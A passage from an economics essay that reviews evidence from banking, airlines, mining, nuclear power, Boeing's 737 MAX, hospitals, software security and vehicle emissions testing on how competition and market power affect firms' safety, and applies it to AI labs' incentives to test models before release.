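Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013), in *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?*, test the U-shape on Spanish banks. Spain's central bank records the interest rates that each bank charges on new business, as well as every loan above €6,000. In the 2007 draft, the measure of risk is the share of a bank's commercial loans on which borrowers have stopped paying as agreed. The measure of market power is the Lerner index:

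Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) / price

A bank with a markup of 1.25 has a Lerner index of 0.2.

The 2007 draft reports that banks with more power in the loan market had fewer bad loans, which supports Keeley over Boyd and de Nicoló. It finds little sign of a U-shape. In that draft and a 2010 version, measures of concentration had no effect on risk. The published article makes the U-shape its main hypothesis, so the drafts may not match its final findings on that point. The comparison also can't rule out that well-run banks both earn higher margins and choose better borrowers.

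Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, test the opposite theory on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialized countries. Their measure of safety, the *z*-score, is the number of standard deviations by which a bank's return would have to fall to wipe out its equity:

*z* = (return on assets + equity / assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

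A bank with an average return of 1%, equity of 9% of assets and a standard deviation of 2% has a *z*-score of 5. Jiménez and colleagues report that an earlier version of this research found lower *z*-scores, and so a greater risk of failure, in more concentrated markets.

The two sets of results may conflict partly because concentration is a poor measure of market power. Jiménez and colleagues describe one study of 69 countries in which concentrated banking systems had fewer crises, and another of 38 countries in which competitive systems had fewer. Both findings can be true, because a third study found that concentrated systems were sometimes more competitive. This is a reason to be wary of predicting how cautious AI labs will be from the number of firms without also considering how easily customers can leave.

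### Towns just above and below 6,000 people

Comparing towns that have many banks with towns that have few does not show whether more banks lead to more lending. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, explains that a town with good prospects may attract new banks and see lending grow at the same time, even if neither causes the other. A better test would compare similar towns where opening a bank is harder in some than in others, for reasons unrelated to the towns' prospects.

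Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, found a natural experiment in nineteenth-century banking law. The founders of a national bank had to raise at least $50,000 if the town had no more than 6,000 people at the last census, and $100,000 if it had slightly more. When a new census put a town above 6,000, the higher requirement applied only to new banks, which gave existing banks some protection from competitors.

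In a 2020 presentation, Carlson and colleagues describe records of 7,315 national banks from 1867 to 1904. More than 95% of the markets they study had only one or two national banks, which makes the study unusually relevant to AI, where two labs make about half the sales. Towns just above and below the line were similar in population growth, industry and banking history. There was no deposit insurance, central bank or prospect of a bailout, so banks did not act in the expectation of government help.

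The higher requirement kept out about one new bank for every four or five towns over the following decade. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, reran the analysis and reproduced nearly all of the results. In towns with the higher requirement, existing banks' lending grew by about 12 to 15 percentage points less over the decade, compared with average growth of about 27%. Their chance of failing was 7 to 9 percentage points lower.

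That is a very large effect, since only about 4% of all banks in the sample failed in a decade. It implies that banks just below the population line failed at about twice the average rate or more. Carlson and colleagues put the difference at about 5 points in a 2019 draft and 6 in the 2020 presentation. The direction is the same in every version, but the size is uncertain.

Calef and colleagues also found that the result for lending usually lost statistical significance when they dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end. The failure estimates came out exactly as published.

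Much of the effect seems to come from the threat of new competitors. Lending also grew more slowly in protected towns where the number of banks did not change, and it slowed soon after the census appeared, before many rivals could have arrived. Carlson and colleagues infer that unprotected banks had been lending more to discourage newcomers. A dominant AI lab could likewise rush releases to discourage potential rivals.

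Banks can fail more often without taking more risks. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which competition thins banks' profit margins and brings them closer to failure. The banks respond by choosing safer loans, but they still fail more often because the loss of profit outweighs the extra care. The distinction matters for AI labs because a lab's accidents harm the public and its bankruptcy does not. If competition only made labs poorer, more of them might close without causing more accidents.

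Carlson and colleagues found some evidence that the protected banks were more careful. These banks had more equity relative to their loans and were less likely to hold large amounts of property seized from borrowers, which suggests that fewer of their loans had gone bad. These estimates are less precise than the estimate for bank failure.

This safety came with less credit for the protected towns, and ten years later they had fewer farms and lower farm output per person. Slower AI releases would similarly leave users worse off in some ways, even if they made accidents less likely.

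### An average close to zero

Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies of whether competition makes banks or banking systems more stable. The studies use different units, so the researchers convert each estimate to a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things move together after allowing for other factors:

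*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and *df* is roughly the number of observations. A positive *r* means that more competition was associated with more stability. With 1,000 observations, a result that just reaches statistical significance has a partial correlation of about 0.06.

The average effect was −0.001, or −0.012 when each study counted equally. By one common standard, even an effect of 0.07 is small. Havránek and Žigraiová also found signs that some researchers had discarded results favorable to competition, but correcting for this produced only a slight positive effect.

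*Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) repeated the exercise and added 762 estimates from 35 other studies. The average of all 1,360 estimates was again −0.001. This rules out an odd choice of studies as the source of the original result, but most of the studies share a weakness that adding more of them cannot remove.

The average might be zero because competition has no effect, or because it makes some banks safer and others riskier. Havránek and Žigraiová say that existing data and methods may also be unable to detect the relationship. Most of the estimates have the same problems with cause and effect as the Spanish and cross-country studies. Carlson and colleagues' study deserves more weight than any one of those estimates, particularly for markets with one or two firms, but it is a single study of small towns. The research moderately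 supports the claim that secure profits make firms cautious in markets with so few firms, but it does not support a general rule that concentration makes an industry safe.

### Expected rescue

A government may be unwilling to let a very large bank fail, because the failure would damage other banks and their customers. Havránek and Žigraiová describe the argument that banks in uncompetitive markets take more risks because they expect the government not to let them fail.

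The bank in the earlier example of franchise value stood to gain $32 million by gambling, against a 10% chance of losing future profits worth $360 million. The expected loss of $36 million kept it prudent. If the government rescues failed banks with probability *g* and lets the owners keep them, the expected loss becomes

(1 − *g*) × $36 million

This is less than $32 million once *g* exceeds about 11%, so even a small chance of rescue can make gambling worthwhile. If the future profits were worth twice as much and the gain from gambling stayed the same, the chance of rescue would have to exceed 56%. Growth can therefore make a company more careful by raising its profits, or less careful by making a rescue more likely.

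The effect of a rescue also depends on its terms. If the government repays the depositors but takes the bank away from its shareholders, the shareholders still lose their future profits, so they keep their reason to be careful. But depositors no longer need to worry about which banks are safe. A government could similarly keep an AI lab's models running while letting its owners lose their stake.

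Keeley's data indirectly measure what depositors expected. The sample consists of large companies, and holders of uninsured deposits would have had no reason to demand more interest from weaker banks if they had been certain of a rescue. They did demand more, so they probably thought they could lose money. The data do not measure how much extra risk the banks took because their owners hoped for help.

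### From banks to AI labs

Modern banks must hold a minimum amount of capital, and supervisors can inspect them and close them. These rules limit how much risk any bank can take, whether it has many competitors or few. AI labs face nothing as strict, so competition could affect their conduct more than it affects a modern bank's. The nineteenth-century banks are a closer match for AI labs, although they too had to report their accounts to a regulator every year.

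Labs also have no insured depositors who lend to them without asking about the risks. Shareholders can lose their whole investment, but they share in the gains if a gamble succeeds, so they may not demand caution. The nineteenth-century results suggest that competition can encourage risk-taking even without deposit insurance.

Boyd and de Nicoló's main theoretical argument that market power makes banks riskier is harder to apply to AI labs. It depends on borrowers who can escape a debt by failing, whereas a lab's customers mostly pay for what they use. An expensive model might push some customers toward a cheaper and less careful competitor, but it would not give them the same reason to take risks.

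The largest difference between banks and AI labs is in who suffers when something goes wrong. When a bank fails, its owners lose their future profits and depositors or the insurer lose money. An owner who tries to save the bank therefore also protects the others, whose potential losses are mostly financial. But an AI model could help somebody commit a serious crime while the lab that built it kept selling it. The banking evidence therefore gives reason to expect labs to be cautious about accidents that would ruin them, but little reason to expect the same caution about harm to outsiders that leaves the business intact.

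A small-town bank in the 1880s could not win the national market by making reckless loans. The banking studies therefore cannot show how careful an AI lab would be to protect its existing profits when it is racing for a much larger prize.

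## Evidence from airlines, nuclear power, aircraft making and mining

Accidents at airlines, nuclear plants, mines and factories can injure or kill people, whereas the losses when a bank takes too much risk are mostly financial. Regulators have counted these accidents for decades, and researchers have used the records to study how safety changes when a company's profits, prices, owners or legal liabilities change. The studies don't isolate the effect of the number of competitors, but they cover things that market power also affects: how much money a company can spare, what it loses by stopping work, and how much of the damage it has to pay for.

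### Companies short of cash

An airline can save money by postponing maintenance, hiring less experienced pilots or keeping old aircraft. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tests whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. It covers 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compares each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin in the previous year. It uses the previous year's margin because an accident lowers profits in the year it happens, so low profits in the same year could be a result of the accident rather than a cause.

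Rose found that a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer in every four million flights. In the basic analysis, the estimate is 1.8 standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely to be explained simply by some airlines having managers who were good at both making money and preventing accidents.

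The link was strongest at small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. At the six largest, which included American, Delta and United, profits had no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to show that the two groups really differed, so Rose also examined incidents, which are hazards that cause no serious injury or damage. Small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of margin, but large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Incident reports are weaker evidence than accident counts, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

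Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the US aviation safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may watch them more closely. If the first explanation is right, extra profit improves safety mainly at companies that could not otherwise pay for it. Anthropic has large reserves of cash and credit, so it could pay for safety without extra profit.

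The accident data also show no increase in risk after 1978, when the US government began letting airlines choose their own fares and routes. Price competition therefore had no obvious effect on safety, although the FAA's safety rules remained in force.

Later research complicates the link with profit. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes work by Madsen on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safer the further their profits were from their target in either direction, with a 7% lower chance of an accident for every 10% by which they missed or beat it. An airline close to its target may be tempted to save a little on safety to reach it, whereas one far above the target has no need to and one far below has nothing to gain. Among airlines below their target in Madsen's data, higher profits therefore went with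 a higher chance of an accident.

Injuries to employees follow a similar pattern. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose with a company's debt. They also rose when a company unexpectedly lost income and fell when it unexpectedly gained income. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), used injury records from individual workplaces and found that changes in income had larger effects at companies with more debt. Higher injury rates were also associated with substantially lower company value. If the injuries caused the lower value, these companies were cutting safety work that would have paid for itself, which suggests that they lacked the money for it.

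Pressure from lenders can have the same effect. Many loans include covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt, and a company that breaks one gives its lender more say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse after a company breaks a covenant, because lenders push for lower costs. AI labs that borrow heavily to build data centers could face similar pressure if their revenue is lower than expected. A lab that sells shares to the public will also have quarterly forecasts to meet. Caskey and Ozel found higher injury rates at listed companies that only just met their forecasts.

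### When each hour of output is worth more

The studies of profit and cash suggest that a boom should make work safer, but injury rates across a whole economy tend to rise in booms. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) explains this apparent contradiction using records from US metal mines.

Higher metal prices give a mine more money for safer equipment, but they also make it more expensive to stop digging. Suppose an hour of safety training prevents injuries that would cost the mine $12,000. If the crew would otherwise dig out $10,000 worth of metal in that hour, the training saves the mine money. If the price of the metal rises by half, the lost output is worth $15,000, and the mine makes more money by skipping the training, even though the work is just as dangerous.

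Charles and colleagues matched the prices of 16 metals from 1983 to 2015 with each mine's quarterly injury reports. World markets set these prices, and no US mine produces enough to influence them. A price rise therefore changes the value of a mine's output for reasons unrelated to how well its managers run it.

A mine had about 1.5% more injuries per full-time worker in the quarter after the price of its metal rose by 10%. Government inspectors also found about 1.3% more safety violations on routine visits. Serious injuries, which employers rarely fail to report, rose too, so the increase is not just a change in reporting. New employees accounted for part of the rise, but injuries also increased among people who had worked at the mine for more than six months.

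To separate the two effects, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that own several mines. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a higher silver price gives it more money to spend at the gold mine without making an hour's work there more valuable. A 10% rise in the prices of metals from a company's other mines reduced a mine's injury rate by about 0.2%, while a 10% rise in the price of its own metal increased injuries at the same mines by about 1.2%. These figures don't directly measure which effect is stronger, because a parent company may pass on only a little of the extra money. But they show that extra cash improves safety even in an industry where high prices make it worse.

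When the price of a mine's own product rose by 10%, injury rates rose by about 1.6% at mines belonging to larger groups, which probably had better access to cash, and by about 0.7% at independent mines. This fits the theory, since a mine that can already afford safety equipment gains little from extra money but still loses more by stopping work when prices are high. The difference is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

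Caution can reduce output. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues study how coal mines respond to a disaster at another mine in the same state, when they can expect future accidents to cost them more. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates were 18% to 80% lower and productivity was 11% lower. Using standard estimates of the value of a life and the cost of an injury, the researchers calculate that the lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the improvement in safety. Most coal mining accidents hurt a few people, so the ratio would be different for an accident that could hurt millions.

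When chips are scarce, an AI lab faces the same choice as the miners, because a chip running safety tests cannot serve customers at the same time. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term compute. The more customers will pay for an hour of a chip's time, the more revenue the lab gives up to run each test, so even a lab with record revenue can find safety work harder to justify than it was a year earlier.

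The size of this effect depends on market power, which the mines don't have. A mine that produces one ton less loses the full price of a ton. A company with market power loses less, because it can charge a little more for what it still sells. If it sells 100 units at $10 and could sell 99 at $10.05, giving up one unit costs it about $5 in revenue, not $10. A dominant lab therefore loses less revenue than a small competitor when it gives up some sales, as long as its customers don't leave for good.

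### When an accident stops production

Mines lose output when they stop for safety work. A nuclear plant also has to stop for some maintenance, but it may lose far more output if it postpones the work and breaks down.

Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run. Hausman's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), gives the variable cost of nuclear power as 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.05 cents for plants that burn fossil fuel to make steam. If a fossil-fuel plant sets the market price at 4.05 cents, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $450,000 a day above its running costs and forgoes that sum each day it is shut. A week's planned shutdown for repairs therefore costs about $3.2 million. If the repairs remove a 20% chance of a 60-day breakdown, they save an average of $5.4 million, so the owner makes money by doing them.

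The same repairs may also make a serious accident less likely, in which case the public gets some safety at no extra cost. But if a repair reduces the risk of a radiation leak without preventing breakdowns, the owner has much less reason to shut the plant for a week to make it.

From the late 1990s, many US states opened electricity generation to competition, and regulated utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. A regulated utility could charge its customers for maintenance and often also for the expensive replacement power it bought during a shutdown. The new owners had to bear both costs themselves. This gave them a reason to prevent shutdowns but also a reason to spend less on maintenance, so it was impossible to predict from theory alone whether the plants would become safer.

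Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compares safety at reactors that changed owners with safety at those that did not, before and after the transfers. She concludes that safety improved at the transferred reactors. The thesis version of the paper gives the size of the changes.

| Measure | Estimated change after transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% |
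| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | −25% |
| Average exposure per worker | −18% |

The estimates are imprecise, but they rule out more than a moderate increase in shutdowns, fires or enforcement actions. The reactors also produced more electricity under their new owners, so they had more hours in which something could go wrong. When Hausman allows for this, the reductions are larger, and those for shutdowns and enforcement actions are statistically significant.

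Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, dispute the result for unplanned shutdowns. After correcting what they consider errors in the data and methods, they find a much smaller effect, which is no longer statistically significant if they leave out 2008 and 2009. Their criticism weakens the claim that profit-seeking owners ran the plants more safely, but it doesn't support the fear that such owners would run them recklessly.

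Some of the new owners had several plants, which let them share expertise. Entergy, for example, once used the company jet to fly a specialist and his equipment from one reactor to another to repair a generator. Sharing expertise spreads its cost across plants, and the same kind of cost spreading favors large companies in research.

Neither study can show whether a meltdown became less likely, because meltdowns are too rare to compare their rates. The incentive to avoid one is also different, because the owners' liability was capped. In 2010, US law required each operator to buy $375 million of insurance and to contribute about $112 million per reactor after an accident at any plant. With 104 reactors, the total was roughly $12 billion, and the government was responsible for anything above that. The owners would have paid only about an eighth of the damages from a $100 billion disaster.

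Nuclear operators had another reason to fear a disaster at any plant, since it could have shut them all down. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's reactors and share good practice. AI labs might set up a similar body if they thought one lab's accident would shut down the others.

Competition is therefore most likely to improve safety where the same work prevents both accidents and interruptions in service. A lab loses sales if a fault forces it to take a model offline, so it has good reason to prevent such faults.

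### When the owner stops paying for the damage

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) uses a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, to test how much liability matters. The decision made it harder to make a parent company pay for cleaning up pollution that its subsidiary had caused, so companies' legal responsibility changed while their business stayed the same.

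Before 1998, federal appeals courts in different parts of the country had disagreed on the question. The decision gave parent companies more protection only in places where the courts had been stricter with them. Akey and Appel could therefore compare factories in those places with factories elsewhere, before and after the decision.

Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. There is no evidence that they produced more or that their parents moved production between plants. Instead, they spent less on reducing pollution. According to *Discussion* (Sussman, 2019), a commentary on the working paper, the factories did 15% to 17% less to cut pollution in their production processes.

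Akey and Appel explain that the increase came from subsidiaries in weaker financial condition. A subsidiary with plenty of money would still have had to pay for its own cleanup, but one with little money could pay almost none of a court judgment, and after the decision nobody could easily collect from its parent either.

An effect of 5% to 9% is modest, but the change in the law was narrow. It left environmental regulation in place, and a parent could still lose money through fines on the subsidiary or damage to its reputation. The study is unusually good evidence that companies do less to prevent harm when they expect to pay for less of it. A lab that placed its riskiest work in a thinly funded subsidiary might weaken its incentive to prevent harm in the same way.

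### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and its European rival Airbus make nearly all of the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus began offering the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular aircraft, and in 2011 Boeing responded with the 737 MAX. Airlines choose aircraft years before they receive them, and a single order can be very large. In November 2011 Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, agreed to buy 230 Boeing 737s for $22 billion, including 201 of the 737 MAX. A manufacturer whose new model was a year or two late could lose many such orders to its rival.

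Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. All 346 people on board died. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor on the outside of the aircraft, although the aircraft had two. On both flights the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Lion Air pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

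During development, one Boeing engineer questioned the reliance on a single sensor, and others raised concerns about what would happen if the software activated repeatedly. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took ten seconds to respond to the software and described the result as "catastrophic". The House committee concludes that Boeing either dismissed the safety concerns or did too little about them.

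JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five main factors from the committee's findings. The first is production pressures, and another is what the committee calls a culture of concealment. A central aim of the MAX program was to spare existing 737 pilots from simulator training, which made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Drawing attention to new software that pilots had to understand would have put this selling point at risk.

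Regulation didn't make up for the weak incentives. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017, and an internal review after the first crash found no violation of its rules. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

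Boeing reported a profit of about $10.5 billion for 2018, so it was not short of money. It also had a great deal to lose, as its losses in every year from 2019 to 2024 showed. By the simple theory of franchise value, it should have been very careful, but that theory assumes a company knows the risk it is taking. The committee describes engineers who made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and managers who did not act on warnings. Pressure to meet a deadline can lead a company to underestimate a danger, and then even a very large potential loss will not deter it.

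The Boeing case shows that a profitable company in a highly concentrated market can still face intense pressure to hurry if it has one strong rival and customers who make large, lasting commitments. It does not show that a market with two producers is dangerous in itself, since Airbus competed for the same orders and had no comparable disaster with the A320neo. Nobody knows how Boeing would have behaved with three rivals or with none.

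Boeing changed the software to use both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. It also reversed its position on simulator training. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and airlines have continued to buy it. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the criminal case over the crashes after Boeing reached an agreement with the Justice Department worth about $1.1 billion. Boeing's shareholders lost a lot of money because of the crashes, but the company remained one of two suppliers, and airlines that wanted to switch faced an already long waiting list at the other.

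### How market power affects the decision to wait

Cash, the cost of delay and liability affect safety in different ways, so one can give a company a strong reason for caution while another gives it a weak one. Market power changes all three. It gives a company more money and more to lose from an accident, and it may keep customers from leaving during a delay, but it also raises the profit on each sale that a delay postpones.

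In a hypothetical example, a lab can spend $50 million to test a new model for 30 more days, which would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. A lab with many close rivals would lose $60 million in profit during the delay and $200 million from customers who leave, and an accident would cost it $10 billion. An established leader would lose $180 million in profit during the delay but only $20 million from customers who leave, and an accident would cost it $100 billion. The table adds two variations on the leader's position.

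| Lab's position | Expected loss avoided | Total cost of waiting | Best choice for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many close rivals | $100 million | $310 million | Release now |
| Secure leader | $1 billion | $250 million | Wait |
| Leader that expects to lose a further $2 billion in future profits to its one strong rival | $1 billion | $2.25 billion | Release now |
| Secure leader that would bear only $10 billion of the cost of an accident | $100 million | $250 million | Release now |

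Only the secure leader waits. Like Boeing in 2011, the leader with a strong rival has large profits and a lot to lose by being late. The lab in the last row has market power and no urgent race, but most of the harm would fall on other people, as in a nuclear disaster.

More cash would not change any of the choices in the table, because every lab in it can afford the $50 million for testing. It would matter to a lab that could not afford the testing, like the small airlines in Rose's study. For the largest AI labs, higher profits are therefore likely to do less for safety than a change in what they lose by waiting or in how much of the damage they would have to pay for.

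## Evidence from markets where buyers cannot see quality

How much a lab loses by being careful depends partly on what its customers notice. A business choosing between two AI models can compare their prices, speed and answers in an afternoon, but it can't easily find out how thoroughly each lab tested for dangerous abilities or how well each protects its systems from intruders. Hospital patients, software buyers and bond investors also have trouble judging quality. Researchers have measured quality in those markets afterwards, by counting deaths, data breaches or defaults, and compared it with the amount of competition.

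### How competition shifts spending

A firm whose product has several kinds of quality must divide its money among them. Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, draw on the Dorfman-Steiner condition, an economic rule under which a firm spends most on the qualities that customers respond to most. In a simple form,

spending on one kind of quality / revenue = *L* × *ε*

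where *L* is the Lerner index, the profit on an extra sale as a share of its price, and *ε* is the percentage by which sales rise when the firm spends 1% more on that kind of quality. As in Spence's analysis of monopoly, only customers who might come or go affect the result.

In an invented example, a hospital's patients can see its waiting times but not its data security. For waiting times, *ε* is 0.1 if the hospital has few rivals and 0.3 if it has many. For data security, *ε* is 0.02 regardless of the number of rivals.

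| Hospital's market | *L* | Spending on waiting times | Spending on data security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rivals | 0.4 | 4% of revenue | 0.8% of revenue |
| Many rivals that can cut prices | 0.2 | 6% | 0.4% |
| Many rivals, prices fixed by the government | 0.4 | 12% | 0.8% |

Price competition halves spending on security, because each extra patient brings in less profit. If prices are fixed, competition improves the visible service without reducing security. If patients had a reliable measure of security and cared about it as much as waiting times, the hospital with many rivals and freedom to set its prices would spend 6% of revenue on security, compared with 4% at the hospital with few rivals. The formula leaves out the hospital's own losses from a breach, which give it another reason to spend on security.

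### English hospitals with and without price competition

Patients of England's National Health Service (NHS) pay nothing for treatment, so hospitals compete for public money. In the 1990s they competed for contracts with local health authorities, which could bargain over prices but had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, found that competition shortened waiting times but was associated with more deaths among heart-attack patients. They conclude that hospitals sacrificed unmeasured quality to improve waiting times, which everybody could see. The government promoted competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997, so the researchers could compare periods as well as places.

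In 2006 the government brought competition back in a different form. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of several hospitals, and patients could get more information about the hospitals. The government also set a fixed price for almost every treatment, so a hospital could no longer attract business by charging less.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compares 162 hospitals before and after this reform. It measures concentration by adding up the squares of the hospitals' percentage shares of patients, so a market with four equal hospitals scores 2,500 and a market with two equal hospitals scores 5,000. After the reform, a 10% lower score was associated with a 2.46% lower death rate from heart attacks, equivalent to a fall from the average of 13.2% of patients to about 12.9%. Hospitals with more competition did not spend more. In the published version,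 heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

Gaynor and colleagues found no such effect when they ran the same comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform, which supports the claim that the reform caused the improvement. Ambulances also take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so the better results are unlikely to come from healthier patients choosing better hospitals. But hospitals were therefore not competing for the patients whose survival improved. The researchers treat heart-attack deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality.

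Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found less encouraging results among patients who could choose their hospital. After the reform, hospitals with more rivals did worse on hip and knee replacements. At a hospital with the average number of rivals, a hip patient's risk of emergency readmission rose by about 0.57 percentage points, from 5.72%. Results for heart bypass surgery did not change. The researchers' rough calculations suggest that hospitals lost more money on each hip or knee replacement than on each bypass. If the fixed price is below the cost of treating another patient, *L* is negative, and a hospital gains nothing by attracting patients. The researchers also found fewer deaths among heart-attack patients, in line with the earlier study, and suggest that hospitals may have moved effort from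 planned operations to emergencies.

The hospital studies therefore support competition under rather narrow conditions. AI labs set their own prices, and in 2026 they were cutting them, so they more closely resemble the 1990s hospitals. A lab short of chips may also resemble a hospital that loses money on hip replacements, since it gains little from attracting customers it cannot serve cheaply.

### Patient data

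Patients find it harder to judge a hospital's data security than its surgery. Gaynor, Hydari and Telang compared about 200 data breaches at American hospitals from 2006 to 2011 across about 380 urban areas, controlling for population, income and the number of hospital beds. Areas with a market concentration score 100 points higher had about 5% fewer breaches. By that estimate, an area with four equal-sized hospitals would have roughly a quarter fewer breaches than an area with five.

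The researchers think hospitals in competitive areas moved money from data protection to things patients notice. Their evidence is that these hospitals were more likely to have visible marks of quality, such as a training program for doctors or a link with a medical school. Hospitals may also try to repair their image after a breach. *Understanding the relationship between data breaches and hospital advertising expenditures* (2019) finds that a breach was associated with a 64% increase in a hospital's yearly advertising spending.

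The main result could simply reflect the number of hospitals. If a city's 1,000 beds are split among ten hospitals instead of two, more organizations can lose a laptop or misplace a file, so the city could have more breaches even if every hospital were equally careful. Comparing individual hospitals avoids this problem, but most of the study's estimates for individual hospitals are too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The study also compares different places, not the same places before and after a change in competition. It fits the theory, but it is much weaker evidence than the English reforms.

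### Software that ships first and becomes secure later

Software buyers cannot see security either. Suppose they would pay $120 for a secure program, which costs $105 to supply, and $80 for an insecure one, which costs $70. If half the programs are secure and buyers can't tell which, they will pay about $100 for either kind. Suppliers of secure programs lose $5 on each sale and leave the market. The price then falls to $80, and only insecure programs remain.

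Anderson used this kind of economics in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) to argue that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical difficulty does. Anderson and Moore apply the argument to races for a dominant position, in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). Software's cost structure and network effects can produce a winner-take-most market, and customers find it hard to switch, so being early matters more than being secure. They write that in such a market, "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational.

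This predicts that companies will neglect security during the race, but not whether the winner will then use its money to improve it or stay careless because its customers can't easily leave.

Microsoft's record fits both possibilities. Windows was already dominant in January 2002, when Bill Gates told employees to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The company then interrupted work on Windows to train its programmers and search for flaws, and later made security reviews a standard part of development. But damaging attacks on its software in 2001 had made the problem visible to customers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from Microsoft's secure market position and how much from embarrassment.

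Two decades later Microsoft was still dominant, and its security had serious gaps. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had read the email of some of its executives after guessing the password of an old test account. Microsoft later promised to tie part of its top executives' pay to security. Its market power gave it the means to invest in security, but the company seems to have invested most after a public failure.

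An AI lab that intends to add safety after it has won is relying on the same sequence. This works only if later versions can repair any harm the early ones do.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

If customers cannot judge quality, somebody else can test it for them, but whether this helps depends on what the tester gains from a good result. New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and lets drivers choose among state-licensed private garages. The state sets the fee, which from 2007 to 2010 was about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most garages also do repairs, and they earned far more from a loyal customer than from the test. Servicing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost about $2,200 a year, roughly half of it gross profit.

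*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzes 28 million tests at 11,423 of these facilities. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, this means about one in a hundred cars that would have failed now passed. The first competitor had roughly three times that effect. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

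The researchers did not catch garages cheating. They infer it from where the effect appears:

- Facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby.
- The effect was strong for cars built before 2001, whose tests mechanics could manipulate more easily, and close to zero for newer cars with a stricter test.
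- Competition had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.
- New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. With no rival nearby, they were stricter than established garages.

It is hard to think of another explanation for all of these patterns. If garages were learning tricks from their neighbors, for example, facilities without outside customers should have learned them too.

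A driver with a polluting car gains if the car falsely passes an emissions test, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage does the test. A business that uses an AI model may likewise prefer a lenient safety test if it wants the model sooner and the harm would fall on outsiders. Publishing more information about quality helps only if the people who choose the product want that kind of quality.

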